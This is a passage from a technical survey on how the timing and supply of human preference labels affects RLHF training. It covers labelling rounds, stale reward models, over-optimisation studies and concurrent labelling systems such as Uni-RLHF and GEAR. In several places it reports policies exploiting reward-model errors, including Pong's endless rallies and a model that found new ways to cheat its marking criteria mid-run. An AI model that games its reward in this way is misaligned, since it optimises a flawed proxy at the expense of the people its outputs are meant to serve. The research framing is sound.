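*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new human comparisons. After every round, Meta gave labellers several of its newest models to talk to, and it made the prompts harder as the models improved. It trained the reward model on all the comparisons so far, but trained the policy mainly on the latest batches. For the policy it used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely without using a reward model's score. Old comparisons are still evidence of what people like, so they remain useful for training a reward model. DPO trains the policy on the labelled answers themselves, so it matters more that those answers resemble what the current policy would write.

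None of these projects tested how many rounds are best. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) ran two rounds with agents that built towers on request, but left open how best to alternate training with human interaction.

### How delivery dates set the length of a round

When a team buys labels from a vendor, the delivery dates in the contract largely determine how long each training round lasts. Suppose labels arrive every Monday, and the team needs three days to train a new policy and check it. The policy is ready on Thursday, but the next labels don't arrive until Monday, so the round lasts a week. If training and checking take nine days, the team isn't ready for the next delivery and the round lasts two weeks. To double the number of rounds, the team would have to cut that work to seven days, because at eight days it would still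 miss the Monday delivery.

Lambert's example of a six-week contract therefore allows at most six rounds, and probably three or four useful ones after the early weeks of calibration. The contract costs about $500,000, or more than $80,000 a week on average, so delaying a round by a week is expensive even if the computers have other work.

The developer also has to keep a working model available for labellers throughout the contract, and ideally replace it as soon as a better one is ready. In the Monday example, anyone who labels from Monday to Wednesday is still judging the old policy's answers. Lambert describes teams that aren't ready and reach the last weeks of a contract with labellers still comparing answers from models the team has little confidence in. Asking for a delay often doesn't work, because vendors book their labellers far ahead. Labels that don't fit straight into the team's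 training software tend to become outdated before anyone uses them.

Vendors can also deliver late. Lambert writes that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

A team can contract for example answers written by people months before it needs them, because those answers don't depend on what the current policy writes. Comparisons of a policy's outputs are harder to schedule because they can't start until that policy exists.

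### Rounds in 2025 and 2026

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent account of repeated training rounds with human labels. It describes 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between January 2024 and September 2025, or about one every six weeks on average. The first seven came before the public launch at the end of July 2024, roughly one a month.

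Each cycle started when a new model went into use. The team collected conversations from users and testers, and trained annotators ranked pairs of answers, flagged needless refusals and rewrote poor responses. The researchers then fitted new reward models, trained a new chat model and compared candidates to choose the next release. A controlled test with real users took seven days, as long as a whole round at Anthropic in 2022. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased use of the chatbot compared with the model they were tested against. Nie and colleagues kept each step fairly small because a policy that moves too far on one set of reward models starts to exploit their errors. More frequent rounds would allow smaller steps, but each round would still need its own release and test.

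Other teams avoid rounds of new human labelling. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, includes an RLHF stage whose rewards all come from a published reward model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The recipe uses prompts from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, but during training it ignores the human choices that came with them. The policy never has to wait for a labeller, because the Skywork team had already collected the labels for the reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used several rounds of human labelling, in which the researchers looked for comparisons that resembled the reward model's mistakes and sent those to be judged next. No policy was training between the rounds, so a late batch could delay only the reward model.

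Where a program can check the answer, developers can leave out the reward model as well, so training doesn't have to wait for human labels. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a final stage of reinforcement learning in which every training prompt has an automatic correctness test. The developers chose this over RLHF partly because errors in a reward model could outweigh the useful signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that training for reasoning and agent tasks often skips preference tuning.

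At least one large product still uses rounds of human labeling, and many projects now do without them, but these examples don't show how common either approach is. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had published both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

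## What missing or uneven labels do to the reward model and the policy

When labels stop arriving, policy training can pause or continue without them. If it pauses, as it did under the pause rule of Ziegler and colleagues, the project loses time, but the reward model doesn't fall behind because the policy doesn't change during the wait. If training continues, the policy gradually moves towards outputs that nobody has judged, and the old reward model has to score them. The reward model is then a *stale reward model*, one that nobody has refitted since the policy moved away from the outputs it was trained on.

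In an invented example, a policy writes summaries, and labellers have compared summaries of 20 to 50 words. In that range, longer summaries are better because they leave out less. The reward model learns to give a summary of $w$ words a score of $0.5 + 0.045w$. The summary's real value to readers is $0.08w - 0.0005w^2$, which peaks at 80 words because longer summaries start to ramble.

| Length of summary | Value to readers | Reward model's score |
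|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 35 words | 2.19 | 2.08 |
| 50 words | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 80 words | 3.20 | 4.10 |
| 110 words | 2.75 | 5.45 |
| 150 words | 0.75 | 7.25 |

The two columns almost agree up to 50 words, so checking the reward model against the existing labels would reveal nothing wrong. Suppose the labels stop and training makes the summaries 10 words longer every hour. The summaries improve for three hours, lose all of that improvement over the next three, and are worse than the 20-word summaries after ten hours. The reward model's score goes up the whole time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it predicts that people will choose a 110-word summary over an 80-word one 79% of the time, when they would actually choose it 39% of the time. Having people make a few dozen comparisons of the policy's current outputs would expose the error.

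If the policy had stopped at 50 words, the reward model would have been just as wrong about long summaries, but the policy wouldn't have written any. The harm from a gap in labelling therefore depends on how far the policy moves during the gap, and a short gap may do no harm.

### How far a policy can go on old labels

This failure is usually called *over-optimisation*, which means raising the reward model's score past the point where doing so improves the real outcome. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained policies against the smaller models with no further labels. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the smaller models' scores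 were still rising.

To measure how far a policy had moved, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the log ratio in the usual RLHF penalty, and its unit is the nat. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

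where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data. A little calculus puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The score falls back to its starting value of zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e$, or about 2.7, times as far.

This gives a rough idea of timing. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A policy whose real quality peaks after 10 hours of training would return to its starting quality after about 27. The two fitted trends come from one set of experiments, so the ratio won't hold exactly elsewhere, but it suggests that a team has some time to notice a decline before the policy loses everything it gained.

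More labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly beat chance. Training on the same labels four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, whereas using four times as many labels helped substantially. So a team waiting for labels probably can't make up for the missing ones by training the reward model longer on those it has.

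Gao and colleagues found that penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting model didn't change the gold score at any given distance from that model, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They also couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If the real quality of outputs follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the most that a policy can gain over the starting model is

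$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible outputs that could answer a given prompt. The logarithm arises because RLHF resembles picking the best of many random draws. The best of a thousand draws from a bell curve isn't much better than the best of five hundred.

Under the formula, moving the policy further helps only until $K$ reaches about $\log(pM)$, after which further gains require more labels. Doubling the number of labels extends the useful distance by about 0.7 nats, however many there were before. With $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the maximum gain by less than 4%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller and up to 300,000 comparisons, curves of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in the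 results.

A team can't turn this directly into a rule for when to stop a training run. Aouad and colleagues improved the policy with best-of-*n* sampling, which draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, and with a mathematical reweighting of the starting model's outputs. They didn't use reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues had found uses far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. The theory also assumes that researchers choose the pairs in advance, knowing nothing about their quality, so it sets a ceiling for offline collection. Labels on an improved policy's outputs could in principle exceed that ceiling.

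### What fresh labels repair

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested what happens when new labels do arrive, running four rounds with a small language model. In each round, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to compare pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, then fitted a new, much smaller reward model and trained the policy again.

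In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances, even when the reward model learned only from the latest round's labels. That round had no more labels than the first, so the improvement can't have come only from having more labels, though the version using only the latest labels had four runs while most others had eight. Keeping the labels from all rounds worked better still.

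Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the new reward model's scores diverged from the gold scores again once the policy had changed enough. Refitting makes a reward model accurate for the policy's current outputs, but the model starts to lose that accuracy as soon as training resumes.

New labels also didn't reliably fix a policy that had already over-optimised. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, over-optimisation in the second round kept the average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to long training making the policy's outputs less varied, which leaves it fewer alternatives to learn from. Averaging the policy's parameters with those of an earlier version led to steady improvement but didn't recover the worst runs. Starting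 again from the original model in every round was the most reliable method. A team that lets the policy train through a gap in the labels should keep a copy of the policy from before the gap, because refitting the reward model afterwards may not be enough to fix it.

### Uneven labels in games and simulated robots

The endless rallies in Pong are an older case of a policy exploiting a stale reward model. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the real goal. An agent rewarded only for not losing points gains nothing by ending the rally.

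They have much less evidence on uneven labels from real people. The simulated one-legged robot Hopper made irregular progress, which the researchers attributed to one contractor who didn't follow the usual labelling schedule. They don't say whether that person labelled early, late or in bursts. Each result with human labels came from a single run, while the robot results with simulated labels were averages of five. Averaging smooths a curve, so the human one would probably have looked rougher even if the contractor had kept to the schedule.

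In the Atari games, 5,500 human labels often did only about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible causes: labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, and uneven labelling rates. They reasoned that uneven rates can concentrate the labels on a narrow range of situations.

The paper's timings show how this could happen. A contractor who takes 4 seconds per comparison gives 1,000 labels in 67 minutes. If the policy trains for 24 hours, those 67 minutes are 5% of the run but provide 18% of the labels. The Atari reward models used only the latest 3,000 labels, so at times three such sessions could have supplied all of a reward model's training data.

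Still, the researchers didn't test the three causes separately, and the content of people's answers also mattered. In the driving game Enduro, human labels worked better than simulated ones because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. These differences would have appeared even if every contractor had labelled at a steady rate.

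A steady rate doesn't guarantee even coverage either. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) works out what happens when a system draws its questions at random from all the attempts recorded so far. Early attempts stay in the pool longest, so they collect the most labels. For a run of $n$ attempts, the expected number of labels for a pair is proportional to

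$$\frac{n}{m-1} - 1$$

where $m$ is the number of the later attempt in the pair. In a run of 200 attempts, a pair whose later member is attempt 11 can expect 19 times as many labels as a pair whose later member is attempt 101. To cover all pairs equally, people would have to label faster as the run went on, because each new attempt forms more pairs than the last. That is the reverse of the falling rate that Christiano and colleagues chose.

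### Fresh and old labels for text

Ziegler and colleagues made the main early comparison of online and offline label collection for language models using real labellers. Offline collection is in effect a gap in labelling that lasts for all of training. People preferred the online policy's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, with 60,000 labels for each policy. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, without explaining the difference.) The researchers also noticed that the offline policy's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate.

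The two approaches did about equally well on the style tasks. The online policy won 50% of the time for positive sentiment and 52% for vivid description. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that this may be because these tasks need very little data. They also adjusted the penalty to keep these policies about 6 to 10 nats from the starting model, which may have left less room for over-optimisation.

The summarisation results are less certain than they look. Each comparison used 1,024 articles with three judges per article, so the choice of articles adds a margin of error of only about 3 percentage points. Variation between training runs is a bigger source of uncertainty. In the same set of evaluations, the Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. If doubling the labels can appear to make a policy that much worse, a 64% win rate between two single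 runs could be partly luck.

Ziegler and colleagues gave their most explicit warning about a different measure, ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. The online policy led by about 3 points on news articles, a gap they said could be "largely noise", and by only 0.1 points on Reddit posts. They also thought it risky to judge a policy with the same pool of labellers who had trained it, since the policy may have learned that pool's habits. Online collection did better on both kinds of text, which makes a real advantage more likely, but its size is uncertain.

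### When feedback stops partway through

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) deliberately cut off the feedback after 30 episodes in two small computer games, one about navigating a maze and the other about driving a taxi. Until then, a program standing in for a person had marked moves as good if they brought the agent closer to its goal and bad if they didn't.

The result depended on whether the agent had anything else to learn from. An existing method, Deep TAMER, predicts the feedback for each possible action and takes the action with the best prediction. It stopped improving when the feedback ended. The researchers' own method, DQN-TAMER, also learns from the game's built-in reward. It chooses the action with the highest value of

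$$\alpha_q Q + \alpha_h H$$

where $Q$ is the predicted long-term reward from the game, $H$ is the predicted human feedback, and $\alpha_q$ and $\alpha_h$ set their weights. The weight on human feedback shrinks by 0.01% at every step, to about 37% of its initial value after 10,000 steps. People's judgements therefore guide the early exploration, and the game's reward gradually takes over. This agent went on improving after the cut-off. Simply making feedback less frequent hurt performance too, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly.

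Most RLHF projects can't copy this solution because they use human labels where no built-in reward exists. It could help with a task such as programming, where automatic tests can check part of the work. In the games, Deep TAMER stalled but didn't get steadily worse, which is a milder failure than the one Gao and colleagues measured. This may be because it uses only the predicted feedback for the next action and doesn't search for long sequences of actions with a high total score, so it has less opportunity to exploit errors.

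*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) reduces the danger by never using human feedback as a reward. Its method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), trains robots and simulated agents to reach a goal, such as a room in a maze. People say which of two situations is closer to the goal, and a model called the goal selector learns from their answers. The agent returns to a situation that the selector rates as promising and explores from there. The policy then learns from each attempt as if the situation it reached had been the goal. A wrong answer can send the agent to explore the wrong room, but the policy still learns correctly how to get there.

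In a simulated maze of four rooms, Torne and colleagues had the system ask a simulated labeller for answers every 1, 15, 100 or 500 episodes. Asking more often let the agent succeed in fewer steps but used more labels in total. The best frequency therefore depends on whether labels or steps are scarcer. Steps are quick in a simulator, so it makes sense to save labels there, but a real robot moves slowly enough that extra labels may be worth the effort. Asking for five labels each time worked about as well as asking for 20 or 100, but asking for only one was much worse.

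They also froze the goal selector partway through, which imitates labellers leaving for good. The earlier they froze it, the more steps the agent needed, but the agent reached the goal even when the selector stopped learning in the second room. A comparison method used the labeller's chosen situations directly, without a learned selector. Two of its four runs failed when it asked for labels every 100 episodes, and three of four failed when it asked every 500. A model learned from past answers can thus keep training going while labels are missing, provided the policy doesn't try to maximise that model's score. But HuGE works only where success means reaching a recognisable state, and it is hard to see how to define a fair summary or a helpful answer that way.

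### What simulated labellers leave out

Apart from the summarization results, nearly all the controlled results above come from programs used in place of human labelers. These programs answer immediately at any hour, so a run has no gaps in labeling unless the researchers add them.

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) at Apple compared such programs with a large group of people. They trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run. They collected labels for the reward model in ten rounds of 100 pairs each. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. The last round came after 190,000 training steps, and the policy then trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels. In the table, a score of 1 means the policy did as well as one trained directly on the task's true reward.

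| Task | Human labels, up to the last round | Simulated labels, up to the last round | Human labels, afterwards | Simulated labels, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Human and simulated labels produced almost the same results until the last round, when the policies trained on human labels fell behind. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target. The problem didn't show up in the agreement between labellers, which rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. In the first round, when people agreed least, policies trained on their labels did better than those trained on simulated labels.

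The policies trained with human labels and those trained with simulated labels diverged during 310,000 steps in which the reward models were not refitted. The reward models learned from human labels may have gone stale faster, but the experiment can't confirm this because it had no version in which labelling continued to the end. Training on old labels isn't always harmful, since the policies with simulated labels did far better after the last round of labelling than before it. Both groups received labels at the same fixed points in training, so the study tests how people's answers differ from a program's but can't measure the effect of answers that arrive irregularly.

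The closest thing to a controlled test of timing comes from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of simulated tasks for comparing methods that learn from preferences. The researchers kept the total number of questions the same and changed only how the questions were spread over training. In one schedule they asked the same number each time, in another they started with twice as many and tapered off, and in a third they started with half as many and built up. Over ten runs of each, neither the decreasing nor the increasing schedule did much better than the even one in most tasks.

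This casts some doubt on the case for asking more questions at the start. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) still does so, with a simulated teacher, on the grounds that early feedback offsets the reward model's random starting state. However, a poor early reward model may do unusually little lasting damage in the method that Lee and colleagues tested, because the method rescores all of the agent's past experience every time the reward model changes. Their labeller also always answered correctly and immediately. The experiment varied the labelling rate gradually, so it did not test a sudden gap, such as a contractor being away for half a day.

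We found no published experiment that varies only the timing of labels from real people. Such an experiment would give every run the same number of labels from the same pool of labellers. Some runs would receive labels steadily, some would receive them in bursts and keep training during the gaps, and some would receive them in the same bursts but pause training during the gaps. With five runs of each kind, researchers could separate the harm done by labels arriving unevenly from the harm done by continuing to train during the gaps.

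Fifteen runs on Atari games would cost about $900 in 2017 prices, based on Christiano and colleagues' estimate of about $61 for the computing and 5,000 labels in one run. For a language model that writes long answers, CH-Wang and colleagues' timings imply about $17,500 in labellers' pay for 10,000 comparisons, so fifteen runs of that size would cost over $260,000 before computing.

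## Labelling while training continues

A training run doesn't have to stop for labels if generating outputs, answering questions, fitting the reward model and training the policy are separate jobs that exchange work through shared storage. Each job continues with the latest material available from the others. The policy can train against the most recent reward model when no labellers are working, and labellers can keep answering stored questions for a while if the policy trainer crashes.

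### The parts and what passes between them

A typical design has three stores and two trainers, and work goes round in a loop:

1. The policy trainer runs the current policy and saves its outputs in an *output store*, with a note of which version of the policy produced each one.
2. A small program picks pairs of outputs from the store and adds them to a *question queue*.
3. A web page shows labellers pairs from the queue. It writes each answer to a *label database*, along with who gave it and when.
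4. The *reward-model trainer* reads the labels, looks up the outputs they refer to, and publishes a new reward model.
5. The *policy trainer* loads the newest reward model, uses its scores to update the policy, and returns to the first step.

Most of the difficult choices concern the queue of items waiting for labels. When it is empty, labellers have to wait, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors sometimes did, but the policy and the reward model keep training.

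When the queue is full, the program can stop adding questions, discard the oldest ones, or pause the policy until people catch up. Pausing brings back the wait the design was supposed to remove, though Ziegler and colleagues chose it deliberately to keep the labels current with the policy. If the program stops adding questions, people keep judging old outputs. Discarding the oldest questions is usually better, because nobody has spent time on them yet.

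The size of the queue also sets a minimum age for the labels. If people answer questions in the order they arrive, a new question waits roughly

$$\frac{\text{questions in the queue}}{\text{answers per hour}}$$

before anyone sees it. At 100 answers an hour, a queue of 1,000 questions means a ten-hour wait, and a queue of 50 means half an hour. But with only 50 questions in reserve, the labellers run out of work half an hour after a fault stops the supply.

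At the beginning there are no labels, so there is no reward model to train against. For the first 10,000 steps, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) rewarded a simulated robot for reaching states unlike those already recorded. The reward was the logarithm of the distance between the robot's current state and its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the recorded states. This reward needs no human labels, and it gives people a more varied first set of clips than a robot moving at random would.

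### The 3,000 labels of 2017

Christiano and colleagues combined these parts into three processes, one for the policy, one for the questions and one for the reward model. The reward-model process never waited for a new batch of labels but kept cycling through the ones it had, processing about one label for every 10 timesteps of Atari play on the team's hardware.

A run of 50 million timesteps took about a day, so the 30,000 timesteps needed for a full pass over 3,000 labels took a little under a minute. A labeller's answer could therefore start to change the reward about a minute after the click.

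For the Atari games, the training process kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would still carry enough weight as the total grew. If 300 labels come in after the policy has discovered a new part of the game, they make up 10% of a 3,000-label buffer, but only about 5% of all 5,500 labels. The difference matters more late in a run, when the scheduled labelling rate is lower and each label is used to correct the reward model for a longer stretch of training.

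Dropping old labels is also risky, because early clips show the policy making basic mistakes that are mostly absent from later ones. Without the early comparisons, the reward model has little data showing that those mistakes are bad, and it may give a good score to a policy that drifts back to them. Most of the language-model projects that worked in rounds kept all their comparisons for training the reward model. A compromise would be to keep every label but sample new ones more often during training.

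### Rescoring old experience

The algorithms that trained the policy in the 2017 system learned from recent experience and then discarded it, so scores from an old reward model soon disappeared. Other reinforcement learning methods save each step in a replay buffer and learn from it many times. They need far less experience, but the buffer fills up with scores from old reward models.

In an invented example, a simulated robot is learning to do a flip. The first reward model has learned that people like spinning. It gives 0.8 to a fast spin that ends in a fall and 0.6 to a slower one that ends in a landing. After more labels, the second reward model has learned that people dislike falls, and it gives 0.1 to the fast spin and 0.9 to the slower one. The store holds ten attempts of each kind, nine from before the change and one from after.

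| Move | First reward model | Second reward model | Average in the store | Average after rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin and fall | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.1 |
| Spin and land | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.9 |

A policy that learns from the stored scores will keep falling over, although the current reward model scores landing much higher. Three new attempts of each kind would be enough to put landing's average above that of falling over, but the policy is unlikely to try landing while landing's average is lower.

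Lee and colleagues solved this by rescoring the entire store with the new reward model after every refit. This takes some computing but no labels. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk from 1,400 comparisons, with ten runs of each version. Rescoring alone improved performance significantly, and adding the exploration phase at the start improved it further.

A program answered the questions in that test, and PEBBLE alternates between labelling and training. The result therefore supports rescoring but doesn't show whether labelling and training should overlap. Rescoring matters more when they overlap, because the reward model may then change at any point in training, not only between phases.

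Rescoring also can't make an old output more like what the policy produces now. It updates the score, but whether the policy should still learn from the output is a separate problem.

### Uni-RLHF and the front flips

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, combined these ideas in a general platform for collecting human feedback. Labellers work through a web page, several can answer at once, and their answers go to a shared database. The researchers argue that most earlier work alternated between training and labelling, which can be inefficient in practice. (They include the 2017 system in that criticism, although its three processes ran asynchronously.)

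The researchers demonstrated the concurrent mode by teaching a simulated two-legged walker to do front flips, a behaviour that is hard to write a reward for by hand. The walker explored without labels for its first 20,000 steps. After that, the system drew 20 random pairs of clips from the output store every 10,000 steps and added them to the queue, where people could label them whenever they liked. After every 50 new labels, the system refitted the reward model and rescored the store.

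The researchers collected 200 labels, enough for four refits. The queue supplied 20 questions every 10,000 steps, so 200 labels took ten batches. A refit came about every 25,000 steps if people kept up with the questions; otherwise it came later, and the walker practised for longer on the old reward model.

The walker learned to do several front flips in a row. This is weak evidence for concurrent labelling, because Yuan and colleagues show only two examples, in pictures and video, and report no score, no elapsed time and no comparison with alternating labelling and training on the same task. Lee and colleagues had already used their alternating method to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip, with 50 human labels. The robots and the tricks are different, so these results don't show that alternating is better, but they do show that either design can teach a flip. The front flips are best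 taken as proof that the concurrent loop runs with real people giving the labels.

### GEAR: robots that train while strangers answer questions

Concurrent labelling suits a physical robot better than a simulated one, because a physical robot's practice can't be sped up and somebody would otherwise have to stand next to it. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built for this situation, called GEAR (Guided Exploration for Autonomous Reinforcement learning). The robot practises on its own while crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge which of two situations it has been in is closer to the goal.

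GEAR takes its central idea from HuGE, the method of Torne and colleagues, in which human answers decide where the robot explores but never serve as the policy's reward. From the answers, GEAR fits a model that estimates the distance $d(s)$ between a situation $s$ and the goal. It then chooses the robot's next target at random, with probability

$$p(s) = \frac{e^{-d(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{-d(s')}}$$

where the sum covers the situations the robot could try next. Suppose a robot has visited a doorway, a hall and a cupboard, with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3. It heads for the doorway 67% of the time, the hall 24% and the cupboard 9%. If wrong answers swapped the estimates for the doorway and the hall, the robot would still go to the doorway on about a quarter of its attempts. Exploration would slow down without coming to a stop.

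As in HuGE, the policy learns only from where the robot actually went, so wrong or missing answers can waste practice but don't teach the policy a wrong goal.

HuGE requires the robot to return to its starting place after every attempt, which on real hardware usually means a person carries it there. GEAR instead alternates between two goals. When the robot reaches the far corner of a room, the starting corner becomes the goal, and practice continues in the other direction. A target that was within reach from the starting place may be out of reach from the robot's current position, so GEAR first removes targets that the robot has rarely or never reached from similar positions. If no targets are left, the robot explores at random.

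The two papers report four tasks on real robots:

| Task | Labels | Robot time | Demonstrations at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot drives across a living room (GEAR) | 453 | 8 hours | about 10 |
| Franka arm pushes a bowl (GEAR) | 200 | 1 hour | 10 |
| LoCoBot picks up and places an object (HuGE) | about 130 | 20 hours | 5 |
| LoCoBot draws (HuGE) | 150 | 6 hours | 5 |

Forty people answered the questions for the TurtleBot and 22 for the Franka arm. Balsells and colleagues report that both robots learned their tasks, but they plot the success rates as curves over training and don't state final percentages. The training wasn't fully autonomous, because about once every half hour someone had to nudge the arm's object out of a corner.

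The researchers compared GEAR with five other methods on four simulated tasks, with four runs each and a program in place of labellers. GEAR did better than HuGE and the preference method of Christiano and colleagues, as well as a method that learns only from its own attempts, one that learns a reward from examples of success, and one with a hand-written reward. Its advantage over HuGE came from checking which targets were reachable. None of these experiments tested whether it helps to let people answer while the robot moves.

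Labelling takes so little time that speed probably isn't the main benefit of training through it. GEAR's crowd workers took about two minutes to answer 12 questions, or 10 seconds each, so 453 answers represent about 75 minutes of work in an eight-hour run. If the TurtleBot had stood still while one person beside it answered each question at once, the run would have lasted about 16% longer. HuGE's labellers could answer 30 questions in under two minutes. At that pace, the 130 labels for the LoCoBot's 20 hours of practice took less than nine minutes. Stopping for them would have added less than 1% to the run, but somebody would have had to be available throughout the 20 hours.

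### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has measured gains from running parts of RLHF at the same time, but mostly for steps done by machines. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which some computers write and score answers while another updates the policy. It performed about as well as Apple's earlier synchronous system, with 37.5% fewer devices and 75% less compute time. The scores came from sources such as reward models, automatic checks and other language models, so these results don't show how much asynchronous human labelling would save.

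*Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) involves people more directly. Its method, RAPolicy, improves a robot that follows spoken or written instructions. The robot works while a separate program trains on its experience, and a human operator can step in to correct a movement. The robot receives the new policy after every 20 updates to the model that estimates long-term reward and five to the policy. The design reduces waiting between practice and training, but it doesn't remove the wait for people as GEAR does, because an operator must be watching at the time to make a correction. The method has no queue of questions because the operator gives corrections, not comparisons.

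For language models, Asghari and colleagues report the largest gain from keeping labels fresh. Their best online method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000. Part of that gain comes from choosing better questions. Training also paused after every batch until the simulated labeller responded, so the experiment supports frequent updates but doesn't test whether labelling and training should overlap.

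They also ran an alternating version, and note that shorter rounds make alternating more beneficial but require more computation overall, because each round trains a new reward model and a new policy from scratch. Adjusting the existing models slightly after each batch avoids this retraining. A team with human labellers could make these small updates whether or not it continues training while waiting for their answers.

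No published study seems to compare an alternating system with a concurrent one using the same live labellers. A team can use its own labelling and training times to estimate how much time a concurrent system would save, but without such a comparison, the effect on the policy's quality is harder to predict.

### A reward that changes during training

In a concurrent system, the reward model can change between one policy update and the next, which may cause trouble even when its predictions stay the same. Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5, then gives them 3.5 and 2.5 after a refit. The predicted preference is unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. But if the policy trainer compares A's score from before the refit with B's from after it, B appears better by one point.

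Christiano and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. Rescoring both answers with the same reward model would also work. Either way, the system should switch to a new reward model in one step, so that no batch contains scores from two versions.

Refitting the reward model may also change which behaviour scores highest. A policy that has settled on one way of acting is then slow to find the new best behaviour, because it rarely tries anything else. Christiano and colleagues chose learning methods that cope well with a changing reward. On the robotics tasks, they also adjusted the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied actions, because the method they used there can otherwise explore too little when the reward changes.

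Developers sometimes change the reward on purpose. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an asynchronous run in which the team updated its written marking criteria as the model found new ways to cheat. Catching a trick mid-run is an advantage over waiting for the end of a round, but changing the criteria makes the reward curve hard to interpret, since a drop may mean that the policy got worse or that the marking got stricter. Scoring a fixed set of outputs with each version of the reward would help to distinguish the two.

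Frequent updates can also make training unstable. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online algorithms improved the policy for a number of batches, and then it collapsed. Their solution was to add a small positive number to every training signal. This worked better than going back to a policy from before the collapse or learning more slowly, though both of those limited the damage. In their system, if one answer has a 60% chance of beating another, it gets a signal of 0.10 and the other gets −0.10. Adding 0.01 (an illustrative value) changes these to 0.11 and −0.09, so the policy learns slightly more from good answers than it unlearns from bad ones.

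### Old questions that crowd out new ones

When questions are added at a fixed rate, they can easily arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose a simulator runs at 100 steps a second and the system adds 20 questions every 10,000 steps, as in the front-flip demonstration. That makes 720 questions an hour, but one labeller who takes 10 seconds per question answers only 360. After five hours, 1,800 questions are waiting, and a labeller who takes them in order is judging clips from two and a half hours ago. A question added at that point will wait five hours.

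The reward model then keeps learning about behaviour that the policy may have stopped producing long before. The age of the most recently labelled outputs will reveal this problem, but a count of labels won't, because labels still arrive at a steady 360 an hour.

Showing people the newest question first solves this without any extra labour. Half the questions never get an answer, but they only take up disk space. Choosing recent outputs for the questions also helps. Uni-RLHF has an option that favours clips close to what the current policy does, although Yuan and colleagues drew their front-flip questions at random from the store. A few older questions are still worth including to guard against the forgetting that comes with a short label buffer.

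### Bad labels that get in before the checks

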